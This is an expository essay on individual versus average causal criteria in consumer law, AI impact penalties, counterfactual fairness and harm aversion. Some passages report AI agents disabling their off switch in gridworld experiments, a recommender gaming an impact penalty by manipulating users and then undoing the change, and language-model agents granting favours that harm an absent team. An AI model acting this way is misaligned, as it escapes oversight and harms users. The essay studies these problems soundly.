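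EU consumer law uses a different test. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a court asks whether a practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the "average consumer", an imagined typical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. The court considers what this person would decide with and without the practice. It does not average the effect over many consumers, and according to the directive's preamble, the test is not statistical.

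Measuring the average effect and asking whether a typical customer would be misled can give different answers. Suppose a misleading price display makes half of a shop's customers spend €50 too much and the other half €50 too little. The average effect on spending is zero, but a court could still find that the display would mislead a typical customer. A trick that fools only the most gullible 2% of customers might pass the court's test, because it would not fool the typical customer.

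The directive has an extra rule for practices that a trader could foresee would distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The court then considers the average member of that group instead. The gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulation might count as such a group, but a trader could reply that nobody had identified them, because the model had learned to recognise them by itself.

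## Can a system be required to have no side effect on anyone?

A recommender may change people's opinions even when it gains nothing by doing so. Carey's definition of an *impact incentive* covers such side effects as well as deliberate influence. It compares an agent's effect on a variable with the effect that a baseline policy, such as showing everyone inert posts, would have had.

### A threshold in every setting

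Let W_π(e) be the value of the protected variable W in setting e when the agent follows policy π. The designer chooses a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c greater than zero. An impact incentive on W is present if every optimal policy π has

δ(W_π(e), W_π′(e)) > c for at least one setting e.

The two outcomes are compared within the same setting, so a rise in one setting cannot make up for a fall in another. Suppose W is a user's opinion on a scale from −10 to 10, the baseline leaves it at 0, and the threshold c is 1. A policy that moves the opinion to 0.5 in every setting stays within the threshold. If there are two equally likely settings and a policy moves the opinion to +4 in one and −4 in the other, it exceeds the threshold, although its average effect is zero.

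If there is no impact incentive, at least one optimal policy keeps W within c of its baseline value in every setting. This is an individual criterion with a tolerance of c, but, as with response incentives, it is guaranteed to hold only for that one policy.

Carey's formula also takes the expected value of the distance. This changes nothing once the setting e is fixed, because in Carey and colleagues' models the setting also fixes any randomness in the policy. Averaging the distance over all settings before comparing it with c would give a weaker rule. A policy that moves the opinion by 10 in one case out of 100 would average 0.1 and pass.

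A causal graph allows an impact incentive when the decision can affect both W and a utility, even along separate paths. An instrumental control incentive, by contrast, needs a single path that reaches the utility through W. If the decision can't affect any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so there is no impact incentive.

### Comparing distributions instead

To check this definition directly, we would need to know what the same user would think under both policies. Carey therefore mentions an alternative that experiments can estimate, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions of W. If P(w) is the probability of the value w under the agent's policy and Q(w) its probability under the baseline, the divergence is

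D(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) log[P(w)/Q(w)].

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions of opinions are identical. An experimenter can randomly assign users to the recommender or the baseline and compare the two groups' opinions. If half the users support a proposal under the baseline and three quarters do under the recommender, the divergence is ¾ log 1.5 + ¼ log 0.5, or about 0.13 with natural logarithms.

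When users 1 and 3 swap sides, as in the earlier example, half the users still support the proposal, so the divergence is ½ log 1 + ½ log 1 = 0. Carey's original definition, which has one setting per user, gives a distance of 1 for both user 1 and user 3.

Listing the opinions by name reveals the swap, because (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). But the baseline gives the new list a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite, as it would be if one opinion had moved only slightly. Names also don't help if the outcome depends on chance, since the earlier system that always reversed one man's opinion would still score zero.

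### How small disturbances spread

No working system could meet a threshold of zero if W covered the whole world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that, physically, "everything done or not done has an impact". Switching on an AI leaves particles in slightly different places, and the differences grow with time.

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) traces the effects of a drive to the supermarket. The car slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. Everything that person does depends on the drive, including any car accidents they cause and any children they have. One drive may not alter any conception, but the risk is significant. A recommender that keeps millions of people reading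 for a few extra seconds is far more likely to alter a conception.

Some of the people affected would never have been born under the baseline. They have no potential outcome there, so the individual effect on them is undefined.

The average effect may still be close to zero, since we have no more reason to expect the drive to cause fatal accidents than to prevent them. But MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this does not help anyone who thinks harming people is harder to justify than benefiting them. They imagine magic dice that will either save a life or kill someone, and that earn whoever rolls them $1. On the usual view, the chance of saving a life does not offset the chance of killing, so rolling the dice is wrong. If driving to the shop is like rolling the dice, people should do as little as possible, a conclusion that MacAskill and Mogensen consider absurd. The philosopher Howard Nye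 argues that the problem remains even if large enough benefits can justify a harm. An AI system built to avoid every individual effect would likewise have to do as little as possible.

### Effects on a person's chances

The drive changes who has an accident, but it hardly changes anyone's probability of having one. If we define an effect on a person as a change in that person's probabilities, most of these remote effects disappear.

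VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, describe potential outcomes of this kind, in which each person's outcome under each exposure follows a probability distribution. Greenland (1987), in *Interpretation and choice of effect measures in epidemiologic analyses*, is an earlier source for the idea. For a yes-or-no outcome, let pᵢ(1) and pᵢ(0) be person i's probability of "yes" with and without the action. The individual effect is then

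τᵢ = pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0).

A system's effect on one person's probability of an outcome is already an average over the chance events in that person's life. Requiring this effect to be zero for everyone is the same as requiring a zero average effect in every group of one person. This brings the individual and average criteria closer together, but they still differ. A system that raises one user's probability by 10 percentage points and lowers another's by 10 affects both users, even though its average effect across them is zero.

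In an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, published as *A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), Vickers imagines that everyone tosses two coins and dies if either lands heads. Taking away one coin lowers everyone's risk of death from 75% to 50%. Vickers argues that there are no hidden types of people who do or don't respond to the removal. In a model that fixed each toss in advance, removing the coin would instead save a quarter of people and make no difference to the rest.

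*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows that the right description of an effect depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose players switch from a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7. If each player's result with each gun were fixed in advance, independently, the switch would kill 5 in 42 players and save 6 in 42. If the spin of the cylinder is truly random, the switch raises each player's chance of survival by 1/42.

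A variant of the example replaces the guns with two antidotes to a snakebite. The old antidote fails for the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails for the one-seventh who have another, independent condition. The proportions are the same as with the guns, but genes now determine which 5 people in 42 die because of the switch.

A designer could misuse this flexibility by calling the genes "chance", which would remove those deaths from the count of individual effects. The opposite mistake is to treat everything as a fixed trait. According to *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), this would imply that a person always reacts to the same treatment in the same way, which is unreasonable in most contexts. Gelman and Mikhaeil also describe a borderline case in which a company loses every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6.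 The number is fixed but unrelated to anything that matters about the customer, so they think it could make sense to treat the loss as random. At the very least, a designer should not average over anything the system can detect, such as a user's gullibility.

Whether responses are fixed or chancy also changes who counts as affected. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (De Paula, 2026) considers experiments in which researchers can only encourage a treatment, for example by inviting people to a course. If everyone's response to an invitation is fixed, the usual estimate of the course's effect describes those who attend only if invited. If responses are chancy, there is no such subgroup, and the estimate averages over everyone, weighting each person by how much the invitation changes their probability of attending.

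*Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) separates lasting differences between people from chance within a person, changes between repeats of a study, and measurement error. Researchers often have to assume which of these are present. The effect on the same person can be positive or negative, depending on which of them the definition of the effect includes.

### Coarser descriptions of the world

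Armstrong and Levinstein also rely on probabilities, but apply them to the whole world. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u rewards the task, R measures impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To give that event a probability, they imagine that the signal that starts the AI has a tiny chance of failing.

They describe each possible world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is such a description, X means that the AI came on and ¬X that it did not, one version of the penalty is

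R = max_V |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

Without the coarse descriptions, Kullback–Leibler divergence could not be used to compare the worlds. It would be infinite, because X is certain in one case and impossible in the other.

The coarse penalty is designed to ignore unpredictable effects on single cases. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and so decides the result. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this as high impact, because many other trivial things could have swung the election.

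But comparing probabilities can also miss deliberate interference. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally likely to win, and an AI hands victory to whichever would have lost. Alice's probability of winning is still ½. Adding more facts to the description can reveal the interference. For example, if the description includes a late poll that normally predicts the winner, the AI reverses the relation between the poll and the result, which changes the probabilities of their combinations. If the description recorded every background factor, comparing probabilities would be equivalent to comparing each setting of those factors separately.

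The formula also considers only one description at a time, so it can miss a large change. Suppose the world could take any of 1,000 equally likely forms without the AI, and any of 1,000 completely different forms with it. R is then only 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other ways of combining the differences, and adding up the differences would reveal the change.

Another of their measures uses a large set of utility functions. It calculates how much learning that the AI was turned on would change each function's expected value, given various other facts. The penalty is the largest change, so gains on one function can't cancel losses on another. If the set included a function for each person's welfare, a penalty of zero would mean no average effect on anyone's welfare.

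Designers can instead keep the individual criterion but narrow its scope, for example by protecting only a short list of variables or ignoring small changes. However, small changes can add up. If ten recommenders each move a user's opinion by 0.5 in the same direction, each stays within a threshold of 1, but together they may move it by 5. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of the same problem with many low-impact AIs. Naiff and Goel still describe a formal definition of low impact as elusive in *Low-impact agency* (2023).

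### Choosing a baseline

An *impact measure* reduces an agent's reward when the agent moves the world away from a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small gridworlds.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the current state with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the state when it began | it takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person can't eat it |
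| Inaction | the state if it had never acted | it rescues a vase for a reward, then puts it back on the belt to break |
| Stepwise inaction | the state if it had skipped only its latest action | in a car that would crash without steering, it pays no penalty for spilling coffee |

The first two problems appeared in the experiments with several of the penalties tested. The car is a thought experiment.

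A measure of deviation can also let effects cancel. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a loss of *empowerment*, roughly the agent's ability to bring about many different states. An agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase could then destroy the vase without penalty, because it would lose some options and gain others. Their own measure, *relative reachability*, averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach, counting any improvement as zero.

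Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a set of extra goals instead of states. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total reward on goal i after action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is proportional to

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

A gain on one goal cannot offset a loss on another, but opposite effects on the same goal can cancel out because each Qᵢ is an expected value. Five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects in one of the gridworlds tested.

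Both measures protect the agent's options directly and people only indirectly. The version of relative reachability that ignores delays does not penalize an agent for changing a user's opinion if the agent can later change it back.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while those penalised for any difference did not. However, penalising gains also discourages improvements.

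### A reason to control what is protected

Carey points out that penalising impact on a variable makes the agent's utility depend on that variable. If the agent can affect the variable, the penalty can create an instrumental control incentive.

The earlier recommender gets 5 clicks from a gardening post and 7 from a grievance post that moves every opinion by 1. If the designer subtracts 3 for each unit of distance between a user's final opinion and the baseline, the grievance post alone scores 4. But the agent can follow it with a rebuttal that loses one click and moves everyone back to the baseline, for a total score of 6. The final opinions then meet the individual criterion exactly, although the agent has manipulated every user twice. A stepwise penalty would count both pushes and reduce the total to 0, so the agent would choose the gardening post.

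Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the designer is worried about deliberate manipulation and wants people to remain free to discover new interests. An impact measure is more suitable when the designer knows what value the variable should have and wants the agent to defend it. For example, a platform might want its recommender to suppress posts by people trying to radicalise users. The designer then intends the agent to have a reason to control opinions, and has to decide which opinions it should preserve.

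Penalties can also make agents less useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback on the later effects of the agents' edits seemed to help them grant favours more safely. One version of this feedback used a counterfactual comparison to identify the code that had broken a test, so the agent learned about an effect in a single case.

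## Is a decision rule that is fair on average fair to each person?

A company can hire men and women at the same rate and still treat every applicant differently because of their gender. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, invent a start-up that does this. In their model, a PhD adds a sixth to an applicant's chance of getting the job, and 30% of applicants have one. The start-up adds a further fifth for younger men and for older women. The average chances are then:

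| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 5% | 25% |
| Older | 25% | 5% |

The unit here is an applicant, and the effect of gender is the change it makes to that applicant's chance. Being a man raises a younger applicant's chance by 20 percentage points and lowers an older applicant's by 20. Half of the applicants are younger, so the average effect is zero.

Comparing hiring rates doesn't reveal the problem either. In the model, the start-up hires about 13% of women and about 13% of men. But about 59% of the women are younger, the age group where women lose, and about 59% of the men are older, the age group where men lose. On average, both women and men would therefore gain about 3.5 points by having been the other sex.

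### From the whole population to one person

Plečko and Bareinboim measure the effect of a protected attribute, such as gender or race, within smaller and smaller sets of people:

1. everyone;
2. everyone of one gender;
3. everyone who shares the traits that gender does not influence, such as age;
4. everyone who also shares other recorded facts, including some that gender may influence, such as education;
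5. a single unit.

If the effect is zero at one level for every such set, it is zero at every level above it in the list. The step from level 3 to level 2 assumes that nothing unrecorded influences both gender and the decision. The converse is false, since the start-up passes at level 1 but fails by about 3.5 points at level 2 and by 20 at level 3.

Several well-known definitions of fairness apply to a population or group as a whole. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, consider proxies, which are variables that stand in for the protected attribute, such as a first name. Their basic definition requires the distribution of decisions to stay the same whichever value of the proxy we give to everyone. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, choose the causal paths they consider unfair and keep the average effect along those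 paths within set limits. Khademi and colleagues (2019) give two definitions, one requiring a zero average effect over everyone and the other a zero average effect among the members of one protected group.

The start-up fails only the last of these. It even passes the proxy test if it guesses gender from first names, since the hiring rate would be 15% whether everyone were given a woman's name or a man's name.

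Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) reject average criteria in *Counterfactual Fairness* because the average effect can be zero even when a rule strongly discriminates against half of the population and in favour of the other half.

### What counterfactual fairness equates

Their alternative, *counterfactual fairness*, compares each person with the same person in another group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded facts, U the unrecorded background factors and Ŷ the prediction or decision. The rule is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every group a, every other group a′ and every possible decision y,

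P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides describe someone whose actual group is a and whose actual record is x. To compute the right-hand side, we first infer from the record which background factors the person is likely to have. We then change the group to a′, recompute everything that depends on the group, including the record, and apply the rule to the result.

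Suppose a test score is a person's talent plus one extra point for anyone in group 1. A woman in group 1 who scores 5 has a talent of 4, and in group 0 she would have scored 4. A rule that rates people by talent gives her 4 in both cases, so it is counterfactually fair. The same rule gives 5 to a man in group 0 who also scores 5. The rule rates him higher because he has more talent, and their scores match only because of her extra point, though the different ratings may look like discrimination between equals.

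The rule needs her group as an input to recover her talent, so leaving out the protected attribute can make a fair rule unfair. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges members of that race. If the insurer also uses race, it can subtract the part of the preference for red that race explains.

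The formula requires two probability distributions to be equal, which does not guarantee that the person would have received the same decision. Plečko and Bareinboim call the original definition ambiguous on this point. One reading requires the decision to stay the same for every person. Another only compares probabilities among all the people who share a group and a record. The paper shows that this comparison averages the individual effects over those people.

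Silva (2024), who co-authored the definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the second reading is the intended one, and that it is still about individuals because it compares a person with herself. The comparison does involve a single person, but the requirement applies to a whole set of people with identical records, so individual effects can cancel out. The requirement is a "same distribution" one, at level 4 of the list.

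Counterfactual fairness is an individual criterion if the rule computes its decision from the recorded facts without chance. The left-hand side then gives one decision a probability of 1, and the right-hand side must do the same, so nobody's decision would change, except in cases with a total probability of zero. The criterion is weaker when the decision depends on something that the record leaves out.

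| Definition | What has to be equal | Can individual effects cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero average effect (Khademi and colleagues) | mean decisions, over everyone or within one protected group | yes |
| Limits on unfair paths (Nabi and Shpitser) | mean decisions along the chosen paths, approximately | yes |
| No proxy discrimination (Kilbertus and colleagues) | distributions of decisions over everyone | yes |
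| Counterfactual fairness (Kusner and colleagues) | distributions of decisions among people with the same group and record | only among those people |
| Stricter version (Kusner and colleagues) | the decision itself | no |

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition by predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. They believed race and sex had biased these grades, as well as the students' earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The typical error was 0.873 for a predictor that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. Their two counterfactually fair predictors, which relied on estimates of the part of a student's results that race and sex did not explain, had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. These errors were about 5% and 6% higher than those of the predictor that used everything, but they were measured against grades that Kusner and colleagues considered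 biased. They tested fairness on data simulated from their own causal model, so the results depend on that model being right.

### A lottery read in reverse

A lottery shows the difference between equal chances and equal decisions. A school tosses a fair coin for each applicant. It admits applicants in group 0 on heads and those in group 1 on tails.

| Coin | Result in group 0 | Result in group 1 |
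|---|---|---|
| Heads | admitted | refused |
| Tails | refused | admitted |

Everyone in the lottery has a chance of ½ and would have had the same chance in the other group. Because the record does not include the coin, the lottery is counterfactually fair. But if the coin had landed the same way, each person would have had the opposite result in the other group.

The stricter version in the table above rules out the reversed lottery. It requires that, given a person's group and record, Ŷ_{A←a}(U) and Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) are equal with probability 1, and in the reversed lottery that probability is 0. Kusner and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which a separate coin toss would have decided the person's result in the other group, so the two results agree half of the time. They prefer the looser definition, partly because they find it unclear whether such independent randomness is unfair. Silva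 calls cases where the two definitions differ "essentially useless".

One argument for the lottery is that nobody could have improved their chances by belonging to the other group. A refused applicant who says "I would have got in if I had been in the other group" is assuming that the coin would have landed the same way. If the toss is truly random, there may be no fact about how it would have landed.

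However, the school has to look up each applicant's group to interpret the coin toss, and it gains nothing by doing so. Plečko and Bareinboim quote a legal test for discriminatory treatment, in which the question is whether a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have had the same outcome. If the toss is part of someone's situation, the lottery fails this test every time.

The equal chances also depend on the coin being fair. If it lands on heads 60% of the time, group 0 has a 60% chance and group 1 has 40%. A school that reads the coin the same way for everyone gives both groups equal chances even if the coin is biased. And if the school tosses one fair coin for the whole year, each applicant's chance is still ½, but every year it admits all of one group and none of the other. The formula allows this too, because it applies to one person at a time.

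If a fair coin is tossed separately for each applicant, the reversal does little harm, though a designer would lose nothing by banning it. The reversal is much harder to defend when it depends on a lasting trait instead of a coin toss, as it depends on age in the start-up's rule. If age were unrelated to gender and missing from the record, the start-up would be counterfactually fair.

Language models that screen job applications raise both problems. A model may infer an applicant's age from the wording of a letter when the auditor's spreadsheet has no column for age. The formula, applied to the spreadsheet, would then average over a trait that the model used. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can receive a yes on one run and a no on the next. To test whether applicants with different names have equal chances, an auditor can change the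 name on an application, run both versions many times and compare how often each receives a yes. The auditor can also replay both versions with the same random numbers to test whether changing the name would have changed that single decision.

### Effects that cancel within one person

Even a rule that passes at level 5 can discriminate. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, women perform one unit better than they would as men, and the company pays men one unit more than women for the same performance. A woman who performs at 10 earns 10. As a man, she would have performed at 9 and still earned 10. Gender has no total effect on anyone's pay, because its direct effect and its effect through performance cancel for each person.

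Silva objects that this example is about existing salaries, whereas counterfactual fairness is a way to build predictions. Designers who think performance should count can use a version of the definition that allows gender to have an effect through performance but not directly. But they then have to decide which causal paths are fair, because the basic formula does not specify this.

### When every optimal rule is unfair

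Everitt and colleagues state a theorem that links counterfactual fairness to a system's incentives. In a model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy changes its decision in at least one setting if the attribute changes.

In the earlier grade-prediction example, the most accurate predictor uses the applicant's high school, which race influences, so some applicants would have received a different prediction had their race been different. More training doesn't fix this, because using the school is part of what makes the predictor optimal. Hiding the school from the predictor does fix it. Gender has no response incentive, so at least one optimal predictor is fair to men and women.

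The theorem connects a definition about probabilities with one about single settings. Everitt and colleagues start from an optimal policy that is counterfactually fair but may involve chance. They define a new policy that, for each set of observations, always chooses the first decision, in some fixed order, that the original policy might take. The new policy is still optimal because the decisions an optimal policy might take given the same observations are equally good. They then argue that its decision does not depend on the attribute in any setting.

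That last step can fail when something else influences both the attribute and what the system observes. Suppose everyone in the north belongs to group 0 and everyone in the south to group 1. Southern schools give all their pupils an ability test. Northern schools would give it only to members of group 1, so nobody there takes it. Half of all applicants are able, and a college gains 1 by admitting an able applicant and loses 1 by admitting anyone else. It does best to admit those who pass and refuse those who fail. Admitting or refusing untested applicants has the same expected payoff, and the college tosses a coin for them.

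This policy is optimal and also counterfactually fair. A northerner has a ½ chance of getting in, and if she had been in group 1, she would have taken the test with the same chance of passing. A southerner would have taken the test in either group. Yet the attribute has a response incentive. In group 1, able northerners would get in and the others would not, but no policy can distinguish between them when neither has taken the test. So under every optimal policy, some northerner's result would be different if they were in the other group.

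This problem does not arise in the grade example, because nothing in the graph influences race. It also does not arise under the stricter version of fairness, because the theorem then follows almost directly from the definition of a response incentive. The restatement in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) uses this stricter version, describing an unfair decision as one that would change if the attribute were different.

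### Is it just demographic parity?

*Demographic parity* is much simpler. It requires decisions to have the same distribution in every protected group, so for yes-or-no decisions, the same share of each group must receive a yes. It compares different people and doesn't consider causes. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds very little to it.

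They prove one theorem in each direction. The first is that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. Averaging the fairness formula over all the records in group a shows that this group would have received the same distribution of decisions if its members had been in group a′. Because the two groups have the same mix of background factors, group a′ actually receives that same distribution.

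The proof of the second theorem starts with any predictor that satisfies parity and treats its output as the person's hidden background factor. Parity makes this factor independent of the group. A predictor that reports the factor would not change if the person's group changed, so it is counterfactually fair.

A small example can test both arguments. Half of each group passes an exam, and a college admits everyone who passes. This satisfies parity. The exam results are compatible with at least three different worlds:

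| World | How someone who passed would have done in the other group | Is the college counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability | passed | yes |
| Unrelated results | passed with probability ½ | no |
| Reversed results | failed | no |

In all three worlds, half of each group passes, so no one can tell from the data which world is the real one. Even an experiment that could assign people to groups at random would give the same results in each. Rosenblatt and Witter prove the second theorem by choosing the first world. They acknowledge that they build the causal model themselves, and they cite earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone else has specified the model.

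Silva's counterexample has the same structure but uses continuous scores. A predictor takes each person's score, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, so that its output has the same distribution in both groups. The predictor is counterfactually fair if the scores that one person would get in the two groups have a correlation of 1, and unfair otherwise. We cannot estimate this correlation from any data, because nobody takes the exam in both groups. Silva argues that Rosenblatt and Witter have mistaken a mathematical construct for a real cause.

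The first theorem also depends on its assumption. Suppose the college admits every applicant from the town and no others, that 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 live there, and that a person's group has no influence on where they live. Changing someone's group would not change their result, so the rule is counterfactually fair, but its admission rates are 70% and 30%. Silva accepts the theorem in the special case where the assumption holds. Plečko and Bareinboim criticise counterfactual fairness for ignoring such associations, since lenders have used postcodes to turn away members of minorities.

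Silva is therefore right that the two definitions differ, though Rosenblatt and Witter are right about the narrower point that every predictor with parity is fair in some world. The two requirements are equivalent if the record contains only a person's group and groups are independent of the background factors. Each further fact in the record makes counterfactual fairness stricter. The world with reversed results is like the reversed lottery, except that the exam result takes the place of the coin and is included in the record. The decisions would flip in the same way, but this now violates the formula because the exam result is in the record.

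Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on several datasets. Two simple methods that enforce parity did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and computing time. One of the simple methods rescales predictions within each group, much like the predictor in Silva's counterexample. Silva objects to the comparison because one of the three algorithms merely left out the protected attributes, which is the approach that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace. The experiments show that parity is easy to achieve, but they cannot show that it protects each person, because that depends on the causal process that produced the data.

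### A balanced bottom line

In 1982, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an employer could justify a test with unequal pass rates by pointing to its overall promotion results. Four Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as supervisors for almost two years on provisional promotions, but failed the written exam required to keep their posts. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of the white candidates. The state then chose among those who had passed, promoting about 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. Its lawyer told the Court that the process as a whole had no adverse impact on the group, although one component did.

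In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this "bottom-line" defence by five votes to four. It held that an employer may not discriminate against some employees merely because it treats other members of their group well. Promoting other people did not help the four employees who had failed.

Justice Powell's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* points to a tension in the majority's reasoning. The employees relied on a rule about "disparate impact", under which a practice can be unlawful because of its results for a racial group, so they did not have to prove that anyone had intended to discriminate against them. If the group's results are enough to establish a claim, an employer might expect to be able to use the group's results to answer it.

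The majority's position lies between an individual criterion and an average one. The court refused to let a gain for some candidates at a later stage cancel a loss for others at an earlier one. An employer whose software rejects too many Black applicants could not defend this by favouring the remaining Black applicants at interview. But the court did not require that each candidate would have had the same exam result as a member of another race, which nobody could have proved. The evidence was a difference between two pass rates, and if the rates had been equal, the four would have had no such claim, even if some of them would have passed had they been white.

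## Can two policies with the same average effect do different amounts of harm?

Two medical treatments can save the same share of patients even though one kills people who would have recovered without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses such a pair to argue that an AI system cannot reliably avoid harm if it only knows how often each action works. The paper defines harm by comparing what happens to a person with what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Some statisticians reject this comparison, mainly because acting on it can let more people die.

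### A mild treatment and a drastic one

Suppose half the patients with some disease die without treatment. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of that 40% recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%, an average effect of 0.3.

The unit is a patient, who has one potential outcome without treatment and one under each treatment. The table shows the combinations of these outcomes if the drastic treatment is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered without treatment as those who would have died without it.

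| Share of patients who would | Mild treatment | Drastic treatment |
|---|---|---|
| recover with or without it | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| recover only with it | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| recover only without it | 0 | 0.1 |
| die with or without it | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Everyone who dies after the mild treatment would have died anyway. But half of those who die after the drastic treatment, a tenth of all patients, would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour the mild treatment for this reason.

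The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption about whom the drastic treatment kills. If the treatment killed only patients who were going to die anyway, its recovery rate would still be 80%, but it would harm nobody. The results of a trial that recorded only recovery rates would be consistent with the treatment harming any share of patients from 0 to 0.2.

### Harm relative to a default action

To measure *counterfactual harm*, we choose a default action ā, such as no treatment, and a utility function U that describes the interests of the person affected. If action a led to outcome y for someone with recorded facts x, the harm is

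h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where y* runs over the outcomes the default might have had. In effect, we replay the case with the default action and see how much better off the person would have been. If they would have been worse off, the harm is zero, so a gain in one possible replay cannot offset a loss in another. The benefit, b, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

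Before anyone acts, we can average the harm and the benefit over the outcomes the action might have. The change in expected utility is then the expected benefit minus the expected harm:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x].

If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the change in expected utility is 0.3 − 0 for the mild treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the drastic one. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, because it accepts any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose maximising the expected value of U − λh instead, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. The mild treatment then scores 0.8 and the drastic one 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ chooses the mild treatment.

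A rule requiring zero expected harm would be a one-sided individual criterion, since it would allow patients to gain but not to lose. The penalty is weaker because it permits harm to some patients if others gain more than 1 + λ times as much.

Avoiding harm is also different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for Alice. The return is normally distributed, with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant with a penalty for variance never makes the clever trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. A harm-averse assistant counts only the losses it adds to those Alice would have had anyway, so it never cancels.

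The harm-averse assistant will still multiply Alice's investment by 20 unless λ is above about 12, because doing so raises her expected return by $1,900 and the expected harm is about $158.

### When an objective leads to needless harm

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that an agent that maximises U − λh, with λ positive, never chooses such an action in any environment, a guarantee that does not hold for other objectives.

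Suppose a hospital's AI system earns a reward that depends on the treatment, the patient's record and the outcome. Its designers want it to avoid the drastic treatment, so they penalise deaths that follow it more heavily. Then the disease changes, and the treatments swap their effects. The mild treatment now cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while the drastic one cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Both recovery rates are still 80%, so retraining the system on new data doesn't change its behaviour, and it keeps choosing the mild treatment even though that treatment now kills some patients.

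No other reward of this kind would solve the problem, because the expected reward for each treatment is the same before and after the swap. A system that always picks the same treatment therefore picks the harmful treatment in one of the two situations.

The general theorem covers any objective that depends only on the action, the recorded facts and the actual outcome. For each such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a strictly harmful action optimal. The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default. It also assumes that outcomes matter enough to the person that, for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other. If the objective is the person's own expected utility, one alternative to the default is enough.

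The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that it is likely. For an agent that maximises expected utility, strict harm also requires an exact tie in expected utility, because the agent would have chosen the less harmful action if that action had higher expected utility.

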